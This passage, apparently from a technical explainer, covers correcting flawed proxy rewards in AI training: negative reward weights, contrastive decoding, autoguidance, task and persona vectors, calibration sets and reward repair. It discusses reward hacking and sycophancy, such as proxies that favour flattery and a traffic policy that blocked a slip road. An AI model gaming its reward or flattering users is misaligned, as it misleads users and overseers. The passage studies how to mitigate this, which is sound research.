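ξ ← ξ − η(v − t), with weight tanh(ξ)

where η is a step size. While v is below the target, ξ rises and training pushes the reward up. Once v overshoots, ξ falls. Since tanh ranges from −1 to 1, the weight turns negative if the overshoot lasts long enough to outweigh the earlier shortfall, and training then pushes the reward down. The researchers don't comment on the negative weights, but they follow from the equations. In a variant that only requires v to reach the target, a different function keeps the weight between 0 and 1, so it can fade out but never reverse.

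Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights, which the researchers had tuned over ten runs. The version that permits negative weights did slightly better than the other, which exceeded its target for intent. The researchers think this may explain the difference. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one small model and an evaluation score that they chose because it declines under overoptimisation.

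A negative weight in this method lowers a score that has gone too far, as with the goals whose best value is in the middle, rather than cancelling a shared error. The method therefore depends on having the right target. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of targets differed from the two proxy points found separately. The weights can also oscillate, since ξ responds to accumulated error and tends to react late. In one long run, training became unstable and the wording score fell below its target.

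*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model. The developer first trains without a KL penalty to find the proxy reward at which the gold score peaks, then trains again with that value as the target. With only one reward, a negative weight means the policy briefly trains on the negated proxy, only to correct for having overshot the target.

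### Steering away from a worse model

The subtracted score can come from a whole model. Weak and strong language models tend to make similar mistakes, such as repeating themselves, but weak models make them more often. Contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses text by the strong model's log-probability minus the weak model's. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the weak model is an expert with a negative weight. People preferred the resulting text to text from standard sampling methods. O'Brien and Lewis found in 2023 that a version of the method improved a large Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K.

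Much of what the weak model predicts is also worth keeping, including most of its grammar. If both models give a word a probability of 99%, the difference in log-probabilities is about zero. If the strong model gives a nonsense word a probability of one in a billion and the weak model gives it one in ten trillion, the difference is 9.2, so the nonsense word scores higher. Li and colleagues therefore consider only words that the strong model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely word. Without such a limit, subtraction rewards whatever the weak model rates least likely, just as a large negative weight on any proxy rewards whatever that proxy scores lowest.

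Image generators provided a clean test of when subtraction works. In autoguidance, which Karras, Aittala and colleagues published in 2024, a good model and a worse version of it both predict how to remove noise from an image at each step. The generator then moves past the good prediction, away from the bad one. At a guidance strength of 2, it uses twice the good prediction minus the bad one. With a worse version that was smaller and less trained, the researchers cut a small model's FID from 2.56 to 1.34. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones.

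"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" also tested guidance on a good model that had been deliberately damaged. When the damage came from randomly switching off parts of the network, a guide model with more of the same damage restored nearly all of the lost quality. The same was true when the damage came from adding noise to both models' inputs. When the two models had different kinds of damage, guidance didn't help at all, and the best setting was to turn it off. A bad model is therefore useful for subtraction only if it has the same kind of flaws as the good one.

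This is an example of the condition μ₂/σ₂ < ρμ₁/σ₁, which also covers the length corrections. The subtracted score must share much of the unwanted part of the main score (a high ρ) and contain little of the wanted part (a low μ₂). Finding a model whose faults match the good model's is harder than finding one that is bad enough, so researchers often make the bad model from the good one. S²-Guidance (2025), for example, gets its weak predictions by skipping random blocks of the image generator, so it needs no second model.

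Developers can also subtract the parameter changes that fine-tuning produced in a bad model. In 2022, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and called the resulting list of parameter changes a task vector. Subtracting a multiple of it from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Reversing the training loss on the same comments also removed the toxicity but destroyed the model's ability to write. One difference between the methods is that the task vector has a fixed length.

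A task vector also contains changes unrelated to toxicity, such as a shift towards the length and format of online comments. In 2025, Fierro and Roger addressed this by fine-tuning a model once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, then taking the difference between the two sets of changes, which cancels whatever the two runs have in common. Subtracting the sycophancy direction made models less sycophantic, and the effect often generalized to new kinds of prompts better than steering the models' internal activations did.

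*Persona Vectors*, also from 2025, finds directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy and making things up. Subtracting a direction while the model writes weakens the trait, but strong subtraction also lowers scores on a general knowledge test, so the direction evidently contributes to other abilities too. The researchers got better results by adding the direction during fine-tuning on data that encourages the trait, which reduced the training pressure to learn it, and then removing the direction afterwards.

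## How can the right sign be found before the policy is changed?

A developer can find the right sign with a calibration set, which is a small sample of the reference policy's outputs labeled with their true rewards. If the better outputs in the sample tend to have lower proxy scores, a small negative weight on the proxy should help. A few hundred labels are usually enough to determine the sign. Finding how large the weight can safely be takes more labels, and by then the developer may have enough to correct the proxy instead.

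### A proxy with a known error rate

Wang and colleagues ran the clearest test, using ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with two to five options each. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text, with a synthetic proxy. The proxy rewarded the right answer with a probability the researchers chose, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Because the model answered with a single letter, they could calculate the tilted policy exactly.

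They used 200 calibration questions to fit two weights. β weighted the proxy, and α multiplied the model's own log-probabilities, so an α above 1 made its most probable answer even more probable. They then measured accuracy on the other 4,041 questions. Without the proxy, the model was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave the most probable one.

With an accurate proxy, the fitted policy mostly followed the proxy and nearly ignored the model, while with a mediocre proxy it relied more on the model. Below the 40% threshold, where the proxy did worse than guessing, the fitted β was negative, and the resulting policies were more accurate than those fitted with β restricted to zero or above. Two other models gave similar results.

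Khalaf and colleagues use HedgeTune to find the weight where the covariance reaches zero. This method also needs a one-off calibration with true scores. They tested it with a proxy that was reversed among its top-scoring replies. From around n = 50, choosing the weight this way raised the average true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, even when the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of replies.

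HedgeTune considers only positive weights, so when the proxy is worse than guessing, the best it can do is return to the reference policy, which scores 63.4% on ScienceQA. Negative weights don't account for the whole gap between HedgeTune and the full method, because raising α alone improves the score by up to 2.7 points.

The 40% threshold is an average over different kinds of question. Suppose a question has k options, and the proxy picks the right one with probability a and spreads its errors evenly over the rest. By Bayes' rule, the weight that correctly updates a well-calibrated model's probabilities is

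β = log[a(k − 1)/(1 − a)]

The weight is negative exactly when the proxy's accuracy, a, is below 1/k, where k is the number of options. A proxy that is right 35% of the time should therefore get a weight of −0.62 on questions with two options and +0.48 on questions with four. A single β for the whole test can't match both weights, so a developer would do better by letting the weight depend on the number of options.

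### Many ways to be wrong

The value of a bad proxy falls quickly as the number of options grows. If a developer picks at random among the options that the proxy didn't choose, the chance of being right is

(1 − a)/(k − 1)

With a = 0.1, this accuracy is 90% for two options and 30% for four, where guessing gets 25%. With a thousand options it is 0.09%, which is worse than the 0.1% from guessing, because a proxy that is right 10% of the time is then 100 times as accurate as guessing.

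Even a proxy that is never right helps little when there are many options. The last column below shows the result of combining such a proxy with a model that is right 60% of the time and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

| Options | Random guess | Guess among the options a never-right proxy rejects | Model at 60%, with the proxy's choice ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
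| 4 | 25% | 33.3% | 69.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1001% | 60.02% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made the general point in a 2007 essay. According to GreaterWrong's *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, a forum page summarising the idea, there are a million ways to get something wrong, and bad reasoning doesn't lead to "antitrue" conclusions that people can negate. Someone who gets 90% of a long true-or-false test wrong must know most of the answers, but someone who gets 99.9% of thousand-option questions wrong may know nothing.

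Showing that a proxy is worse than guessing is also hard when there are a thousand options. A proxy that is right half as often as a guesser picks the right option 0.05% of the time instead of 0.1%. Telling those rates apart at two standard errors takes about 16,000 labelled questions, and knowing that the proxy is worse would raise a guesser's accuracy only from 0.1% to 0.10005%.

Negating a proxy can help even when a chat assistant has far more than a thousand possible replies to a prompt, because the replies often fall into a few kinds. When a user states a false belief, the assistant can either agree or correct it, and a proxy that consistently scores agreement higher is a two-option proxy with the wrong sign. Negating it will produce more corrections, but it won't help the assistant choose a good correction over a bad one unless the proxy also scores bad corrections above good ones.

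### Measuring the covariance

The calibration set should contain several replies to each prompt, sampled from the reference policy so that each kind of reply appears as often as the policy produces it. True rewards can come from an answer key, careful human judges or, as Khalaf and colleagues suggest, a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every reply. The source of these rewards must not share the proxy's flaw. If the proxy and the judges both reward flattery, for example, the proxy will appear to have the right sign.

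For two replies to the same prompt, calculate

(g₁ − g₂)(r₁ − r₂)/2

On average, this product equals the covariance of g and r for that prompt. Multiplying it out gives two terms like g₁r₁, which average E[gr], and two like g₁r₂, which average E[g]E[r] because the replies are independent. Effects shared by all replies to a prompt cancel in the differences, and averaging over prompts gives the slope described earlier.

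Telling a correlation of −0.1 from zero at two standard errors takes at least 400 independent pairs of true and proxy scores. The standard error of a correlation estimated from N such pairs is about 1/√N when the real correlation is small, so 2/√N must be at most 0.1. Comparing replies only within prompts loses one independent pair per prompt, so a developer needs two replies to each of 400 prompts (800 labels) or five replies to each of 100 (500 labels).

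Four hundred pairs is a minimum. If the true correlation is −0.1, an estimate from 400 pairs will have the wrong sign only about 2% of the time, but half the time it will be less than two standard errors below zero. With 800 pairs, it will be at least two standard errors below zero about 80% of the time. The corresponding minimum for a correlation of −0.3 is only 44 pairs. A correlation of −0.1 may not be worth detecting, because by the formula given earlier, a KL divergence of 0.5 would improve true reward by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

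The calculation also assumes that prompts are alike. Suppose the correlation is +0.4 on 60% of prompts and −0.4 on the rest, with equal spreads of scores. The average correlation is then +0.08. With 100 prompts, the standard error is at least about 0.04 however many replies the developer labels, because the estimate still depends on which prompts were sampled. More prompts would help, but it would be better to identify what distinguishes the two groups and give each its own weight.

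### Choosing the size of the weight

The covariance predicts the effect of a small weight. For larger ones, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an estimator that uses the same data. With n replies to a prompt, the estimated change in average true reward is

Σ gᵢ exp(βrᵢ) / Σ exp(βrᵢ) − (1/n) Σ gᵢ

The first term is an average in which each reply counts in proportion to exp(βr), and the second is the ordinary average. Like the exact formula from the same paper, this estimator works for negative weights, provided the averages it estimates are finite. The developer can try any number of weights without drawing new replies or training anything.

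In tests on summarisation and safety, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 replies per prompt. Those tests measured the same reward that they tilted towards, so a computer could supply every score, whereas collecting a thousand human judgements per prompt would be much harder.

Fewer replies are enough if the developer plans to use soft best-of-n. With n replies to a prompt, the first term is exactly the average true reward that soft best-of-n would get by choosing among them. Eight labelled replies per prompt therefore give an unbiased estimate for a system that chooses among eight candidates, as long as there are enough prompts.

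The full tilted policy is harder to assess when β is large in magnitude, because the estimate then depends on a handful of replies. A sample of n replies is only about as informative as n/(1 + χ²) equally weighted ones, where χ² measures how far the tilted policy is from the reference policy. In the earlier example of the assistant that rarely refuses, 1,000 replies have an effective sample size of about 130 at β = −1 and barely more than one at β = −2. It is sensible to ignore any β for which the effective sample size falls below a few dozen.

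Wang and colleagues' gradient ascent starts every weight at 1. If the curve has a peak on each side of zero, this search will probably find only the positive one, so a second search from a negative weight is worthwhile. The algorithm can also subtract a small penalty for large weights, which the researchers used for the maths problems but not for ScienceQA. Without a penalty, a proxy that is always wrong on the calibration questions has no best finite weight, so the fitted value depends on when the search stops.

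A weight chosen because it did well on the calibration set will look better there than it really is. The developer should therefore compare it with a weight of zero on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Holding back some replies to the same prompts isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the weight works on new prompts.

The test set often needs to be larger than the calibration set. At an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is 3.4 points with 200 questions and 0.75 points with 4,041. The 2.7-point difference between LLaVA's two baselines would have been hard to detect with 200 questions. Comparing two weights on the same questions reduces the error in the difference, since much of the sampling error is common to both.

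These estimates describe only the policy that produced the replies. Training the model on a flipped reward will change its replies, and the covariance may then change sign. It is safer to train a little, sample and label new replies from the updated policy, and measure the covariance again before continuing.

### Replies missing from the sample

A calibration set can't reveal problems with kinds of replies it doesn't contain. A set of 200 replies from the assistant that rarely refuses has an 82% chance of containing no refusals.

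In such a sample, the average true reward appears to keep rising as the weight becomes more negative. At β = −3, the estimated average would be about 0.86, but the real average is close to zero. Testing on another 200 replies from the reference policy is unlikely to reveal this error, because they will probably contain no refusals either. Replies sampled from the tilted policy would reveal it immediately.

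If the 200 replies do include one refusal, the sample overstates how often refusals occur by a factor of five, and the best weight appears to be about −0.55 instead of −0.87. That error is in the safe direction, but it shows how much the result depends on a single reply.

The proxy can help find such replies because it takes little compute to run. A developer could draw 10,000 replies, score them all with the proxy, and pay people to judge only the lowest-scoring 50. On average, ten of the 10,000 would be refusals, and all ten would be among those 50. When estimating the effect of a weight, the developer must count these extra labels at their real frequency, or refusals will have far too much influence on the estimate.

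Choosing by rank also limits the damage from kinds of reply that the samples missed. A kind of reply with probability q appears among n candidates with probability at most nq, so keeping the lowest scorer selects it at most that often. If a particular kind of reply is absent from 200 samples, its probability is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, and keeping the lowest scorer of four would produce it at most about 6% of the time.

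### Using the labels to repair the proxy

When the estimated covariance is close to zero, the best choice is usually to give the proxy a weight of zero, which leaves a working policy unchanged. When the covariance is clearly negative, the labels used to estimate it may support a better correction than negating the proxy.

One simple repair replaces the proxy with h(r), the average true reward of replies that have proxy score r. The sign then takes care of itself, because

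Cov(g, h(r)) = Var(h(r))

which is never negative. The equation also holds under every policy that tilts the reference policy by h(r), since such a tilt treats replies with the same score alike and so doesn't change h. Increasing a positive weight on h(r) can therefore never lower the average true reward for that prompt. In the refusal example, the average approaches 0.9 as the weight grows, whereas tilting by −r ends in nothing but refusals.

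The guarantee requires the correct h, and estimating h takes more labels than estimating a sign. If a developer divides 400 labelled replies into ten bands by proxy score, each band's average has a standard error of about a sixth of the standard deviation of the true reward. Easy questions raise both the proxy score and the true reward, so a developer who combines prompts should first subtract each prompt's average from its scores. It is safest to assume a low true reward for proxy scores with no labels, so that the repaired assistant does not drift into refusals just because nobody has judged one.

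A function of the proxy score can't separate good and bad replies that have the same score, so the developer needs other information about the replies to do that. If other scores are available, the developer can use them with the Σ⁻¹μ weights described earlier.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, go further and train a neural network to correct the proxy step by step. In each round, they train a policy on the current version of the proxy and compare its behaviour with a reference policy's. They then fit the correction to preferences between the two, with two penalties. The first discourages changes where the original proxy already ranked the pair correctly. The second applies where the proxy ranked the pair wrongly, and favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better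 one. Both penalties fade over time so the method can still learn other kinds of correction.

In these terms, negating a proxy means adding a correction of −2r at every step, including steps where the proxy was right. Usually a much smaller correction is enough. One of their tasks uses the average-speed proxy that led cars to block a slip road. Lowering the score for blocking the road would correct this behavior while still rewarding faster traffic elsewhere.

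The researchers tested the method on four tasks known for reward hacking: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, traffic and a small grid world. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a new reward from preferences alone and optimising the original proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. It also reached good performance with fewer preferences, except in the traffic task. It worked even when the reference policy was random.

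Each result averages only three runs, and a computer generated the preferences from the true reward. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The study didn't compare repair with a negated proxy, so it doesn't show how much better repair would be than a well-chosen negative weight.

With very few labels, negating the proxy may work better than training a new reward model. Negation only requires the sign of a single weight, which a few hundred labels can determine. A new reward model has to learn from examples what good replies look like, and Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons for style alone.

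### Where to collect more labels

A developer who can afford further labels has to decide which replies to send to the judges. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose choosing prompts on which the proxy and the policy disagree. They draw eight replies to each prompt and calculate, for each reply,

| (r − mean of r)/(standard deviation of r) − (log p − mean of log p)/(standard deviation of log p) |

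where the means and standard deviations are those of the eight replies. The result is large if the proxy scores a reply highly and the policy rarely writes it, or the reverse. They select prompts where the average is high and where the two rankings of the replies also differ.

Disagreement between the policy and the proxy doesn't show which one is wrong. In the safety experiment, the researchers deliberately trained the two on different categories of harm, with one category in common. The proxy gave a high score of 3.91 to advice on concealing toxic waste because it hadn't been trained on that kind of harm. It gave −1.95 to a harmful reply in a category it had been trained on. Negating the proxy would correct the first score but make the second wrong, whereas labels can correct the first without changing the second.

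Liu and colleagues then retrained the proxy on the new labels and used it to train the policy. A stronger reward model supplied the labels and scored the final policies.

| Labels used to correct the proxy | Safety score (lower is better) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Randomly chosen | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Chosen by disagreement | −2.90 | 3.36 |

When GPT-4o supplied the labels instead, choosing by disagreement again beat random choice by similar margins. Even with random choice, the labels made a large difference, so most of the improvement on the safety task came from having labels at all.

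The strictest selection rule picked the fewest replies and gave the best scores. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the most extreme disagreements are the most useful to label. But the randomly chosen sets, which were matched in size, also did better when they were smaller. On the safety task, the random score improved from 2.27 with the largest set to −0.64 with the smallest. Fewer random labels shouldn't help, so something other than the choice of replies must affect these scores, perhaps variation between training runs.

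Labels on prompts selected for disagreement are also unsuitable for finding the sign. The proxy is most likely to be wrong on these prompts, so the covariance on them may well be negative even if it is positive on ordinary prompts. A developer should first find the sign using a random sample of prompts, then look for disagreements.
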